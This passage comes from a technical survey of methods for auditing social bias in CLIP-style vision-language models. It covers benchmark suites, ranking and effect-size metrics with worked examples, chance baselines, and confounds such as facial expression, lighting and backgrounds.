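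A general word list can show that a model favours one group over another, but not which stereotype is responsible. It also works poorly if the words describe the groups. The negative words that Janghorbani and de Melo used include "terrorist", "undocumented" and "paralyzed". CLIP matched pictures of people with physical disabilities more strongly with "paralyzed" than with any other word. Paralysis is a physical disability, so the match is partly descriptive and is weak evidence that the model associates such people with unpleasantness. Words such as "agony" and "misery", which name no group or condition, are better for measuring that association.

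### Suites that include their own pictures

Some suites come with pictures chosen to fit the text. VisoGender has 690 images covering 23 occupations. The simplest show one person, and the model chooses between captions such as "the doctor and his stethoscope" and "the doctor and her stethoscope". Others show two people, such as a doctor and a patient. Annotators recorded each person's perceived gender, which determines which caption counts as correct.

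The hardest items show two people of different perceived genders, so the model must identify the doctor before it can choose the pronoun. Hall and colleagues found that CLIP got only 36% of these right, compared with 50% for guessing. A gender gap on these items may therefore reflect errors in matching people to roles, which makes the single-person items a cleaner test of gender bias.

Hall and colleagues started with the occupations in Winogender, a test of gender bias in language models. They dropped any occupation for which they could not find five suitable pictures of every gender combination. They excluded plumbers, for example, because they found fewer than five pictures of a female-presenting plumber with a male-presenting client. This keeps the suite balanced but removes some heavily gendered jobs, where stereotypes may be strongest.

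VisoGender is also small, with only 20 two-person pictures per occupation, so a top-ten list contains half of them. It can support an average over its 23 occupations, but it is weak evidence about any one of them. It also stores web addresses instead of pictures, so some pictures may be unavailable for a later audit.

Janghorbani and de Melo's MMBias dataset leaves out race and gender because earlier work had concentrated on them. It covers five religions, four national groups, physical and mental disability, and sexual orientation, with comparison groups of people without disabilities and heterosexual people. Each of the 14 groups has 250 Flickr pictures. The team used 10 to 12 search terms per group, and annotators removed irrelevant results. A test item might compare a picture from the Muslim set with "compassionate" and "terrorist". The dataset also includes phrases such as "This is a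 Muslim person", which let an auditor test the text encoder without pictures.

A photograph can only suggest a person's religion or sexual orientation through clothing, a building, a ceremony or a symbol, and a search engine is likely to return the most recognisable examples. Janghorbani and de Melo acknowledge that their pictures contain many stereotypes and do not represent the groups. MMBias therefore tests how a model responds to depictions of Muslims on Flickr, for instance, and the model may respond differently to a Muslim in ordinary clothes.

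VLStereoSet uses pictures that contradict a stereotype and, as Janghorbani and de Melo explain, measures how often a model still chooses the stereotypical caption. It builds on StereoSet, a test for language models. One StereoSet item has the model complete "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with "soft", "determined" or "fish". VLStereoSet keeps these three kinds of answer (stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and nonsensical) and adds a picture that supports the anti-stereotypical one. Choosing the stereotype is then an error, and the nonsense option helps reveal models that cannot match pictures with captions at all. But traits such as determination are hard to photograph, so a wrong answer can also mean that the picture was unclear.

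### Encoders and text generators

Audits often cite these suites together, although some do not work on CLIP-style models. The clearest case is *ModSCAN* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which tested three models that generate text: LLaVA-v1.5, MiniGPT-v2 and CogVLM. To test for gender bias, it showed the model two UTKFace portraits side by side, matched for race and age but differing in gender, with an instruction such as "Tell me the spatial location of the nurse." The model's answer, left or right, showed which person it had chosen. For race, the portraits were matched by gender and age instead.

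ModSCAN uses ten occupations, ten descriptors such as "thug" and "person stealing", and 14 persona traits. Ten of the traits, including "bookworm" and "slob", come from the computer game *The Sims*, and the other four are possessions that suggest wealth or poverty. In a second kind of item, the model gets a generated image with no people in it, such as a messy room, and has to classify the owner as male or female. Jiang and colleagues left occupations and descriptors out of these items because pictures of nurses or firefighters usually show a person whose gender is visible.

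CLIP cannot follow such instructions. An auditor could use CLIP to compare how well each portrait matches "a photo of a nurse", but that would be a different test, without the side-by-side layout or a language model. LLaVA-v1.5 contains a CLIP image encoder, so a biased answer may come from either the encoder or the language model. A ModSCAN score is therefore evidence about the whole assistant and cannot replace an audit of its encoder.

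The same applies to *Melange* (2026), a multimodal-assistant benchmark with 126,400 synthetic images in 12,640 scenarios. *Melange* separately analyzes cases in which a model commits to a biased answer. CLIP-style models cannot withhold an answer because they return a similarity score for every image-text pair.

| Suite | One test item | Built for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's added labels | A face with 21 labels, including "suspicious person" | CLIP |
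| So-B-IT | Faces ranked by their match to "a photo of a homemaker" | CLIP-style models |
| PATA | A person in a laboratory, with "Photo of a genius" and "Photo of a bio-terrorist" | CLIP and other models that score image-text matches |
| Communion and agency words | A face with "a photo of a friendly person" | People; Hausladen and colleagues adapted them for CLIP |
| VisoGender | A doctor with a patient, with "the doctor and her patient" and "the doctor and his patient" | CLIP-style models; captioning models can take only the pronoun test |
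| MMBias | A picture from the Muslim set with the word "terrorist" | CLIP and other models that score image-text matches |
| VLStereoSet | A picture that contradicts a stereotype, with three captions | Models that score image-text matches |
| ModSCAN | Two portraits with "Tell me the spatial location of the nurse" | Models that generate text |

VisoGender runs its pronoun test differently on CLIP and on captioning models. CLIP compares the picture with two complete captions, while a captioning model is given the start of the caption and assigns a probability to "his" and "her" as the next word. Hall and colleagues suggest that this difference partly explains why captioning models do better, so an auditor should be careful about attributing the whole gap to bias in CLIP.

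### What a word measures

Validated words are better for comparing groups or models. They cover both ends of a dimension, and other researchers can reuse them without relying on one team's intuition. But the communion and agency lists contain no occupations, animals or crimes, so an audit limited to them would miss a model that labels people "gorilla". Ad hoc lists are useful for harms with a known history and for exploration, as long as the auditor retests any surprising result with new words and pictures.

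It also matters whether a photograph can show the trait. So-B-IT's behaviour category includes "happy", "angry" and "surprised", which a face can express, so a gap between groups may only reflect the expressions in the photographs. "Tall" and "muscular" are visible in a full-length picture but mostly not in a cropped face. "Uninsured" and "abortion seeking" are not visible in any portrait, so nothing in the picture justifies matching them with one group more than another.

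Some words barely describe faces, so ranking portraits by them may produce an order with little meaning. Hamidieh and colleagues propose testing a caption by averaging the similarity scores of the faces that best match it, then comparing that average with those for 10,000 common English words. "A photo of an actor" should score much higher than "a photo of an apple". An auditor could use this test to remove weak captions before comparing groups.

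Other words describe the groups themselves. "Old", which So-B-IT lists under appearance, accurately describes an older face, so in an audit of age, a strong match with it shows only that the model recognises age. Prejudice would appear as strong matches with words that do not mean old, such as "lethargic" or "incompetent". In an audit of race, a strong match with "old" may mean that the dataset's photographs of one group show older people.

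Gendered vocabulary causes a similar problem. In the OpenCLIP results, the top appearance word was "handsome" for men and "pretty" for women, as expected from English usage. The top occupation for men was "delivery man", and the occupation list also includes "actress", "waitress" and "policeman". These words are too few to account for much of the category's average gender bias, but they can easily appear among its most striking examples. Neutral forms such as "delivery driver" would avoid this.

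"Buddhist", the religious word most associated with East Asian faces in OpenCLIP, is harder to classify. Buddhism is common in East Asia and the word is not an insult, so the match does not show hostility. Yet a face does not reveal a person's faith. If a search for "a photo of a Buddhist" returns only East Asian people, it leaves out Buddhists of other backgrounds and misrepresents East Asians who are not Buddhist. This is stereotyping and unequal representation, but not denigration. "Undocumented", the top education and employment word for Latino faces, is more harmful because it suggests that someone has no legal right to live in a country.

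It helps to sort words by what they measure before averaging their scores. So-B-IT's religion category mixes "christian", "buddhist" and "hindu" with "fanatical", "intolerant" and "superstitious". Hamidieh and colleagues found that religion was one of the categories with the largest racial differences, but the category average cannot show whether the models mainly linked races with particular faiths or with insults about religious people. An auditor would need to score the two sets of words separately to find out.

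## Turning similarities into a bias score

After choosing images and words, the auditor reduces thousands of similarities to a few numbers. Researchers use several measures to do this.

An invented example makes the measures easier to compare. An auditor uses the neutral prompt "a photo of a clever person" to search an archive of 5,000 portraits of women and 5,000 of men. The top 100 results show 70 women and 30 men.

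### Label rates, harm rates and relative gaps

A forced-choice test starts with a count. For a group *g* and a set of harmful labels *E*, the label rate is

$$
p_g(E)=\frac{\text{images of group } g \text{ whose best-matching label is in } E}{\text{all images of group } g}
$$

If the model labels 600 of the 5,000 men and 400 of the 5,000 women in the archive "criminal", the label rates are 12% and 8%. The harm rate is the same calculation for all the images together, here 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. It doesn't show how the harmful labels are split between men and women, since label rates of 20% for men and zero for women would also give 10%. It also depends on the proportion of men and women in the archive. With 8,000 men and 2,000 women, the original label rates would give a harm rate of 11.2%.

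Relative-gap skew compares two groups:

$$
S_{A,B}=\frac{|p_A-p_B|}{\min(p_A,\,p_B)}
$$

For rates of 12% and 8%, the score is (0.12 − 0.08)/0.08 = 0.50, so one group gets the label 50% more often than the other. The score does not show which group that is or how common the label is. Rates of 0.12% and 0.08% also give 0.50.

| Men labelled | Women labelled | Harm rate | Difference | Relative gap | Men's rate ÷ women's rate, 95% interval |
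|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 of 5,000 | 400 of 5,000 | 10% | 4 points | 0.50 | 1.33 to 1.69 |
| 6 of 5,000 | 4 of 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.04 points | 0.50 | 0.42 to 5.3 |

The second row is based on ten pictures. Its interval is consistent with a model that labels women more than twice as often as men, and labelling one more woman would reduce the gap from 0.50 to 0.20. If the model labelled no women, the gap would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

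The difference in percentage points has the opposite weakness, since 0.04 points looks negligible even when one group suffers 50% more harm than the other. Researchers on hiring often divide the smaller rate by the larger and compare the result with 0.8, a rule of thumb that *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) describes as influential but often criticised. Both rows of the table give 0.67, which is below the threshold, so this ratio also needs to be reported with the counts.

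For race, Al Sahili and colleagues average the relative gap over all 21 pairs of groups. This average is far more sensitive to a group that the model rarely labels than to one that it labels often. If six races have a label rate of 2% and the seventh has 3.8%, the average is 0.26. If the seventh has 0.2% instead, which is also 1.8 percentage points from the others, the average is 2.57. A high score may therefore mean that the model applies a harmful label to one group unusually rarely, rather than unusually often.

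### Skew among the top results

Retrieval tests use a different kind of skew. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, defined it for LinkedIn's search for job candidates, and Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, applied it to CLIP. It compares a group's share of the top *k* results, $q_g$, with a target share, $t_g$, that the auditor chooses:

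$$
\text{Skew}_g@k=\ln\frac{q_g}{t_g},\qquad \text{MaxSkew}@k=\max_g\,\text{Skew}_g@k
$$

The archive is balanced, so each group's target share is 0.5. Women's skew is ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.34 and men's is ln(0.3/0.5) = −0.51. MaxSkew is the larger value, 0.34, and MinSkew is the smaller, −0.51. Because skew is a logarithm, a group at double its target share and a group at half its target share have skews equally far from zero.

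The logarithm must be natural, as Geyik and colleagues define it. Their example, however, gives the logarithm of 0.5 as −0.3, which is the base-10 value; the natural logarithm is −0.69. In base 10, the 70–30 split would score 0.15.

The score also depends on *k*. Every skew shrinks towards zero as *k* approaches the size of the pool, because the top results then include almost every image. Berg and colleagues took the top 1,000 of FairFace's validation images, about 9% of them. Hamidieh and colleagues examined the top 100 of the larger training split, only about 0.1% of it, which is a far more extreme part of the ranking.

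MaxSkew measures only the most over-represented group. Sakai, Kim and Kang (2022) object in *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness* that skew scores ignore every group between the best and worst treated. MaxSkew can also be low when a group is completely absent. If the results contain no Indian faces and the other six races share the places equally, each has a sixth of the results instead of a seventh, and MaxSkew is only ln(7/6) = 0.15. MinSkew would expose the problem, but because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the auditor would have to report the absence in words.

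### Entropy and NDKL

Normalised entropy takes every group into account. Hamidieh and colleagues use it to summarise the top 100 images for each word in So-B-IT. With *G* groups, it is

$$
H=-\frac{1}{\ln G}\sum_{g} q_g\ln q_g
$$

Normalised entropy is 1 when all groups have equal shares and 0 when one group fills the list, so lower values mean more bias. The 70–30 split scores 0.88, and the list without Indian faces scores 0.92. Moderate imbalances barely lower the score, so a 60–40 split gets 0.97. Like the relative gap, normalised entropy does not show which group the model favours. Using it also assumes that the groups are equally represented in the pool.

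Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a related measure that allows any target:

$$
D_{KL}=\sum_g q_g\ln\frac{q_g}{t_g}
$$

For the 70–30 split, *D* is 0.08. When the target shares are equal, normalised entropy is 1 − *D*/ln *G*, so reporting both adds no information.

Normalised discounted KL divergence (NDKL) brings in the order of the results. The auditor calculates the divergence for the first image alone, then for the first two, and so on down the list, and takes a weighted average:

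$$
\text{NDKL}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{KL}(\text{top } i)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/\log_2(i+1)}
$$

NDKL depends on the order of the results. For the same 100 results, it is about 0.60 when all 70 women come first and about 0.35 when all 30 men come first.

NDKL has no sign either, so swapping every woman for a man and every man for a woman would leave it unchanged. Geyik and colleagues acknowledge this and add that it is harder to interpret than skew. Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022), in *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, list 13 desirable properties for such measures. One is the ability to show which group is at a disadvantage, which they find that measures of the NDKL type lack. They also describe exposure measures, which add up the weights of the positions that each group occupies. With the same logarithmic weights, women in the example receive 78% of the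 exposure if they come first and 56% if they come last. These figures are easier to read than 0.60 and 0.35, and they still show the direction of the bias.

The weights also fall slowly. In a list of 100, the first ten images have only 22% of the total weight, and in a ranking of the whole archive of 10,000, the first 100 have about 2%. Sakai and colleagues cite two groups of researchers who think this decline is too slow to reflect users' attention.

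Sakai and colleagues propose replacing KL divergence with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a fixed upper limit and still works when a target share is zero. For age, they suggest measures that account for the order of the groups. KL divergence scores a shift from people in their twenties to people in their thirties the same as a shift to people over 70 if the target shares are equal.

### Effect sizes

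The measures so far look at the winning label or the top of a ranking. Association effect sizes use the similarities of all the images. The version that Hamidieh and colleagues call C-ASC takes a caption *c* and a group *G*:

$$
\text{C-ASC}(c,G)=\frac{\text{mean similarity of } c \text{ to } G-\text{mean similarity of } c \text{ to everyone else}}{\text{standard deviation of the similarity of } c \text{ to all images}}
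$$

In the earlier example with four portraits, women's mean similarity to "friendly" was 0.0065 higher than men's, and the standard deviation across all four was 0.0079. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives a score of 0.82, which is conventionally a large effect, though four portraits are too few to establish it.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes it possible to compare models whose similarities have different spreads. *They're All Doctors* (Abdel Magid, Wang et al., 2024) reports the difference without this division, which makes it easier to trace back to the model's output but harder to compare across models.

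C-ASC adapts the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which researchers devised for language models. WEAT compares two target sets, *X* and *Y*, by how strongly they associate with two attribute sets, *A* and *B*. The targets might be pictures of women and men, and the attributes pleasant and unpleasant words:

$$
s(w,A,B)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)
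$$

$$
d=\frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{SD}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}
$$

A positive *d* means that *X* leans further towards *A* than *Y* does. The sign shows the direction of the bias, an advantage over MaxSkew and entropy.

Two values of *d* are comparable only if the tests have the same design. Berg and colleagues used words as the targets, so they divided by the spread across words, whereas C-ASC divides by the spread across images. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran tests of both kinds, with words as targets and with images as targets, in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They counted any *d* of at least 0.2 as significant, but this threshold concerns only the size of the effect and doesn't rule out chance. Chance alone usually produces a value further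 from zero than 0.2 when each group has ten images, but almost never when each has 5,000.

An effect size close to zero does not guarantee balanced search results, because it compares average similarities, while a search returns only the images with the highest ones. If the similarities in the archive follow bell curves with the same spread for women and men, a *d* of about 0.3 is enough to put 70 women in the top 100, although women would make up only 56% of the top half. If the averages are instead identical but women's similarities are spread 20% more widely, *d* is zero, yet about 76 of the top 100 are women.

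Berg and colleagues rejected WEAT for CLIP as unstable because its sign changed between FairFace and UTKFace, and again with small changes to the wording of the prompt. They preferred MaxSkew and NDKL as more robust. Part of that robustness comes from the fact that these measures don't record which group is favored. A prompt that returns 60% women and a rewording that returns 60% men both have a MaxSkew of 0.18, so the score stays the same even though the bias has reversed. WEAT's change of sign may have reflected a real dependence of the model's bias on the photographs and the wording.

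Better materials reduce the instability only a little. When Ghate and colleagues replaced the usual pleasant and unpleasant words and pictures with ones that people had rated, the variance of *d* across 131 models and 26 tests fell from 0.62 to 0.59. The choice of faces also affects the results. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) compared a CLIP model's gender effect sizes with how often words accompanied pictures of women in its training data. The correlation ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 depending on the photographs used to test the model.

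### Markedness

Linguists call a term marked when speakers add a word to set it apart from the assumed default, as in "female doctor". In a CLIP-style model, an auditor can compare a prompt that names a group with one that does not:

$$
M_g=\frac{\text{images of } g \text{ closer to "a photo of a person" than to "a photo of a } [g] \text{ person"}}{\text{all images of } g}
$$

A high value suggests that the model treats the group as the default. Hausladen and colleagues, for example, found that the plain prompt scores higher far more often for White faces than for Black or Asian ones. Hamidieh and colleagues cite Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that CLIP's default "person" lies close to its representations of White, middle-aged men.

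The cause of a gap is harder to establish. The plain prompt may fit White faces especially well, or the prompt with "White" may fit them badly, perhaps because captions seldom state that someone is white. The measure also counts a narrow win for one prompt the same as a clear one. It does not show that the model links anyone with a bad trait, so it cannot replace a test that uses crime or trait words.

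### Two measures called "Max Skew"

Berg and colleagues use "MaxSkew" for the logarithmic measure, while Al Sahili and colleagues use "Max Skew" for the relative gap. In the archive example, the logarithmic measure is 0.34. The relative gap is 1.33, because 1.4% of the women and 0.6% of the men appear in the top 100. A reader who mistook one measure for the other would think that one audit had found four times as much bias as the other.

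For two groups of equal size, a relative gap *r* converts to the logarithmic score as

$$
\text{MaxSkew}=\ln\frac{2+2r}{2+r}
$$

so a relative gap of 0.50 becomes 0.18. No such conversion exists for an average over many pairs of races. The size of a score sometimes reveals which measure it is. Against equal targets, the logarithmic score cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of groups, so Al Sahili and colleagues' highest race score, 5.28, must be a relative gap. Lower values could be either, and the reader has to check the formula.

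### Race and gender scores have different ceilings

With two groups and equal targets, MaxSkew reaches its maximum of ln(1/0.5) = ln 2 = 0.69 when one group fills the list. The maximum rises to ln 7 = 1.95 for FairFace's seven races and ln 14 = 2.64 for its 14 combinations of race and gender. The same score can therefore describe very different lists. A list of 100 results with 70 women scores 0.34, and so does one with 20 East Asian faces when the target for each of the seven races is one seventh, because both groups have 1.4 times their target share.

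Berg and colleagues overlook this when they describe CLIP's racial bias as more than twice its gender bias, based on MaxSkew scores of 0.549 and 0.233. The race score is 28% of its ceiling and the gender score is 34% of its own, which reverses the order. Their NDKL scores have the same ceilings, and dividing by them also reverses the order. The scores therefore don't support the claim that CLIP is more biased by race than by gender, though they don't prove the opposite either.

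Combined groups raise the same difficulty. For one CLIP model on FairFace, Abdel Magid and colleagues report bias scores of 0.40 for race, 0.24 for gender and 0.63 for both together. The higher combined score may simply reflect the larger number of groups, rather than especially bad treatment of some combinations. It is 24% of its maximum possible value, compared with 21% for race and 35% for gender.

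One remedy is to divide by the highest possible score, as *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (Yang and Stoyanovich, 2016) does for an earlier relative of NDKL. That maximum may be lower than the logarithm suggests. For example, FairFace's validation split has only 396 Middle Eastern women, too few to fill a list of 1,000. Scaling also doesn't remove a second difference between scores for two groups and scores for seven, which is due to chance.

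### Chance and uneven pools

A random selection of 100 portraits from a balanced archive rarely contains exactly 50 women. MaxSkew is positive whichever gender is overrepresented, so these chance imbalances do not average to zero. The average MaxSkew for such selections is about 0.08 with two groups and 0.31 with seven. The table gives these averages for a large, balanced pool. For seven groups, the relative gap is averaged over all pairs of groups.

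| Measure for the top 100 | 70 women, 30 men | Exact balance | One group fills the list: 2 groups | One group fills the list: 7 groups | Random order: 2 groups | Random order: 7 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxSkew | 0.34 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.95 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| KL divergence | 0.08 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.95 | 0.005 | 0.03 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.88 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Relative gap | 1.33 | 0 | No value | No value | 0.18 | 0.4 |

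A gender score of 0.34 is strong evidence that the ranking is related to gender, because a random order produces a split of 70–30 or worse less than once in 10,000 tries. The same score for race is no evidence of bias, because a random order gives some race at least 20 of the 100 places nearly half the time. With seven racial groups, a random order produces a score of about 0.52 or higher, which means at least 24 faces of one race, less than 5% of the time.

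A larger *k* lowers the baseline. At *k* = 1,000, it is about 0.025 with two groups and 0.11 with seven. Averaging over many prompts does not bring it down to zero, because random scores are never negative.

An uneven pool raises the baseline further if the auditor sets equal targets. Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) set equal targets for FairFace's validation split in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*. White faces make up 19% of that split, compared with a target of 14.3%, so a ranking that ignored race would score about 0.29. A ranking that ignored gender would score 0.06, because 53% of the faces are men.

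For age, the problem undermines the result. More than half of the images show people in their twenties and thirties, so at least one of those two age bands makes up over a quarter of the pool. If Chuang and colleagues kept FairFace's nine bands, a ranking that ignored age would score at least 0.84. The two CLIP models they report scored lower, at 0.797 and 0.703, so neither score is evidence that the models favour any age group. Using each group's actual share of the pool as its target would have avoided this.

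### What to report

The choice of main measure depends on how people will use the model. If a product applies a fixed cut-off, such as one label per picture or 20 results per page, a label rate or a skew at that cut-off best describes the product's behaviour. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* recommends measures that average over many positions when the cut-off is uncertain, for example because users scroll through the results.

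Whatever the measure, readers need the number of images in each group and how many of them received the label or reached the top *k*. They can calculate almost any other score for labels or top results from these counts. A MaxSkew score should come with MinSkew, the value of *k*, the targets and the number of groups.

To find the no-bias baseline, the auditor can keep the model's ranking fixed, shuffle the group labels among the images, and recalculate the score, repeating this at least a thousand times. The average of the shuffled scores is the score to expect when the ranking is unrelated to group, and the top 5% show how high the score can get by chance. This works for any of the measures that compare groups, and it accounts for unequal group sizes in the pool.

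A full report of the archive result would state that the top 100 contained 70 women and 30 men, from 5,000 of each in the archive. It would give women's share as 70%, with a 95% interval of 60% to 78%, and MaxSkew@100 as 0.34, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.45. For comparison, it would include the average MaxSkew@100 for a random order, which is 0.08, and note that fewer than 5% of shuffles score above 0.18. The intervals cover only chance variation in which photographs are in the archive. To measure how much the result depends on the wording, the auditor has to repeat the search with other versions of the prompt and report the spread.

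## Checking that a difference comes from race, gender or age

A gap between two groups can be far too large to be due to chance and still have a cause other than race, gender or age. For example, the women in a collection may smile more than the men. Anyone who searches that collection will see the resulting gap, but an auditor who attributes it to gender is wrong about the cause, and the gap may disappear in a collection where the men smile as much as the women.

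In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) re-examined a well-known test of three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems had made the most errors on dark-skinned women in a set of portraits of Scandinavian and African members of parliament. Two classifiers that Balakrishnan and colleagues trained showed the same pattern on a copy of that set. But almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, so hair length varied along with skin colour. When the team generated faces in which hair length and skin colour varied separately, the errors depended on gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but not on skin colour.

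The experiment covered only the team's own classifiers, so it does not establish why the commercial systems failed. It also doesn't excuse them, because misclassifying a woman for her short hair is still an error. But it does change the remedy, because adding more dark-skinned women to the training data may not help if they all have long hair.

### The CausalFace experiment

Hausladen and colleagues applied the same method to OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32, using CausalFace, a set of synthetic faces from *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) that differ in one attribute at a time. They compared each face with words for eight dimensions: warmth, competence, positive and negative agency, positive and negative communion, and progressive and conservative beliefs. They put each word into four templates, such as "A photo of a friendly person" and "This is a friendly person".

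Before comparing groups, they subtracted each image's similarity to the same template without the adjective. For image *i*, adjective *d* and the set of templates *T*, the score is

$$
\Delta(i,d)=\operatorname*{mean}_{t\in T}\left[\cos(i,t(d))-\cos(i,t(\varnothing))\right]
$$

where $t(\varnothing)$ is the neutral version, such as "A photo of a person". The subtraction matters because CLIP matched even the neutral prompts unequally, with Asian women scoring significantly higher than every other group and Black men significantly lower. Suppose an Asian woman's portrait scores 0.250 for "friendly" and 0.245 for the neutral prompt, while a Black man's scores 0.238 and 0.230 (invented numbers). Her raw score for "friendly" is higher, but the word adds only 0.005 to her score and 0.008 to his.

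Subtracting the neutral prompt's score can change group averages and search rankings. It doesn't affect a forced choice between two adjectives, because it lowers an image's score for both by the same amount. A search engine ranks by raw similarity, so the gap between groups before subtraction still reflects what its users see.

To compare the attributes, Hausladen and colleagues drew pairs of faces that differed in only one of them, such as a frowning and a smiling version of the same person. They measured the absolute change in Δ, using 1,000 pairs for each of the eight dimensions. Switching to a different generated person of the same race, gender and age changed Δ the most. Smiling changed it more than age did, and lighting changed it about as much as age (p = 0.06 for the difference).

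The ranking depends partly on how large a change the researchers allowed. They required a minimum difference on the dataset's scales for age and smiling, but a broader smile and extra years have no common unit. Individual identity has a large effect, but this is less of a problem because individual differences mostly average out over hundreds of faces. If one group smiles more than another, adding more faces does not remove that difference.

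Smiling made faces match both positive words and progressive words such as "modern" better. But scores for progressive and conservative words were strongly correlated (0.90), so the increase is weak evidence about perceived politics. Changes in lighting and pose also mostly moved the scores for opposite words in the same direction, with average correlations of 0.93 for lighting and 0.79 for pose. Scores were highest under even lighting and lowest when the light came from below. An auditor who tests only positive words could therefore mistake the effect of poor lighting in one group's photographs for prejudice. Testing negative words as well would show that their scores had also fallen.

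### Extreme scores for Black women

When frowning, Black women had the lowest scores of the six race-and-gender groups on seven of the eight dimensions, all except negative agency. These scores were extreme but not uniformly unfavorable, since CLIP matched their faces unusually poorly with "dishonest" and "threatening", which are negative communion words, as well as with "trustworthy".

Black women's scores for warmth, competence, positive communion and conservative beliefs also rose most steeply with smiling. The least-smiling Black women had the lowest competence scores of any group, and the most-smiling had the highest. An audit could therefore report that the same model favours or disfavours Black women, depending on the facial expressions in the photographs it uses.

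Asian men scored highest on positive agency, conservative beliefs and negative communion. More smiling lowered negative communion scores for men but raised them for Asian and Black women. For White women, the scores fell and then rose as smiling increased.

Age affected the scores of Black and White women differently. Black women scored highest for warmth when young, lowest in middle age and higher again in old age, while White women showed the reverse. Competence scores fell with age for both groups, more steeply for Black women, and stayed roughly level for men.

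Hausladen and colleagues did not find these age patterns for Black women when they repeated the analysis on the real photographs in FairFace and UTKFace. They argue that uncontrolled expression, lighting and pose hid the patterns. That is plausible given how much smiling affects the results, but the patterns could also come from how the generator draws ageing Black women. Testing real photographs matched for expression, lighting and pose would help to decide between the two explanations.

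The experiment is also limited to one checkpoint, two genders and three races. The age series uses a single expression, lighting and pose, so we don't know whether a smiling older woman would follow the same curve. Backgrounds also differed by race, with the lightest for Asian faces and the darkest for White ones. The male and female faces differ in hair and beards, so a "gender effect" in CausalFace may include an effect of hair. Hausladen and colleagues count these differences as part of gender, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues treated hair length as a separate attribute.

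### Objects and backgrounds

In pictures of whole scenes, the setting can also cause a difference. *Balancing the Picture* (Smith, Farinha and colleagues, 2023) examined COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs that researchers often use to measure gender bias. Men were over-represented in its sports scenes, and women in its kitchens, bathrooms, streets and parks. Even with every person blacked out, a classifier given one picture of a man and one of a woman would tell which was which 63.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.9% when the people were visible.

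The team then tested a search model with no concept of gender. The researchers replaced words such as "man" and "her" with neutral ones, and the model ranked captions by the distinctive words they shared with the query. On a gender-balanced sample, its MaxSkew@100 was 0.18, almost the same as CLIP's 0.19, while a random order scored 0.07. A benchmark can therefore produce a score like CLIP's from the scenes alone, although this does not prove that CLIP's own score arises this way.

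Smith and colleagues built a synthetic contrast set, pairs of images that differ only in the attribute being tested, to separate the effect of a person's gender from that of the background. They cut the person out of each COCO photograph, used an image editor to produce a man and a woman, and pasted each into the same background. They then searched the edited images with gender-neutral captions.

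| Model | MaxSkew@100, balanced real photographs | MaxSkew@100, contrast set |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| CLIP-clip (debiased) | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| DebiasCLIP (debiased) | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-400M | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-2B | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The differences between models shrank from 0.06 to 0.02, which suggests that much of the apparent gap came from their responses to scenes. Smith and colleagues also attribute most of the measured gender bias to scenes, but the table does not support that, because CLIP's score fell by only a tenth. Both pictures in a pair have the same background, so a model that responded only to backgrounds would return men and women in nearly equal numbers. The background therefore cannot explain a score of 0.18, which is equivalent to a 60–40 split.

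Any difference that remains could be a response to gender or to flaws in the editing. Smith and colleagues warn that the editing tool may exaggerate gender by adding pink clothes or beards. They also used CLIP to filter out poor edits, which left 3,973 of 11,541 photographs. These may be the ones in which CLIP recognises gender most easily.

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, altered the surroundings of people in images without changing the people. They blacked out 10%, 20% or 30% of the detected objects, blurred the background, or shifted the colours or brightness. In a check on the strongest alterations, human viewers still gave the original gender label at least 99.5% of the time. They then ranked gender-balanced sets of images against 85 adjectives and 97 occupations. The table shows the results for CLIP ViT-B/32 and how often a classifier correctly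 guessed a person's gender from a list of the objects in the picture.

| Collection | Gender guessed from objects | MaxSkew@1000, original | 10% of objects masked | Background weakly blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 76% | 0.126 | 0.112 | 0.142 |
| FACET | 71% | 0.160 | 0.127 | 0.172 |
| MIAP (from Open Images) | 73% | 0.204 | 0.171 | 0.213 |
| PHASE | 81% | 0.180 | 0.158 | 0.250 |

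The same pattern held for the other models. Across five models, four collections and three strengths, masking objects lowered the average score in 59 of 60 cases, and blurring backgrounds raised it in 59 of 60. If gendered backgrounds had been inflating the scores, blurring them should have lowered the scores. Blurring may increase the person's influence on the model's output relative to the background's, or it may make a snapshot look like a studio portrait.

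Blurring can also change individual results a great deal. When Hirota and colleagues searched for "A photo of an unkind person" with a SigLIP model, weak blurring replaced nine of the top ten pictures.

Brightness served as a comparison. It had little relation to gender in three of the collections, and altering it changed their bias scores by less than 3%. In PHASE, where a classifier could correctly guess gender from brightness 60% of the time, altering it changed the scores by as much as 13% for one model. This supports the view that features linked to gender in a dataset affect its bias scores.

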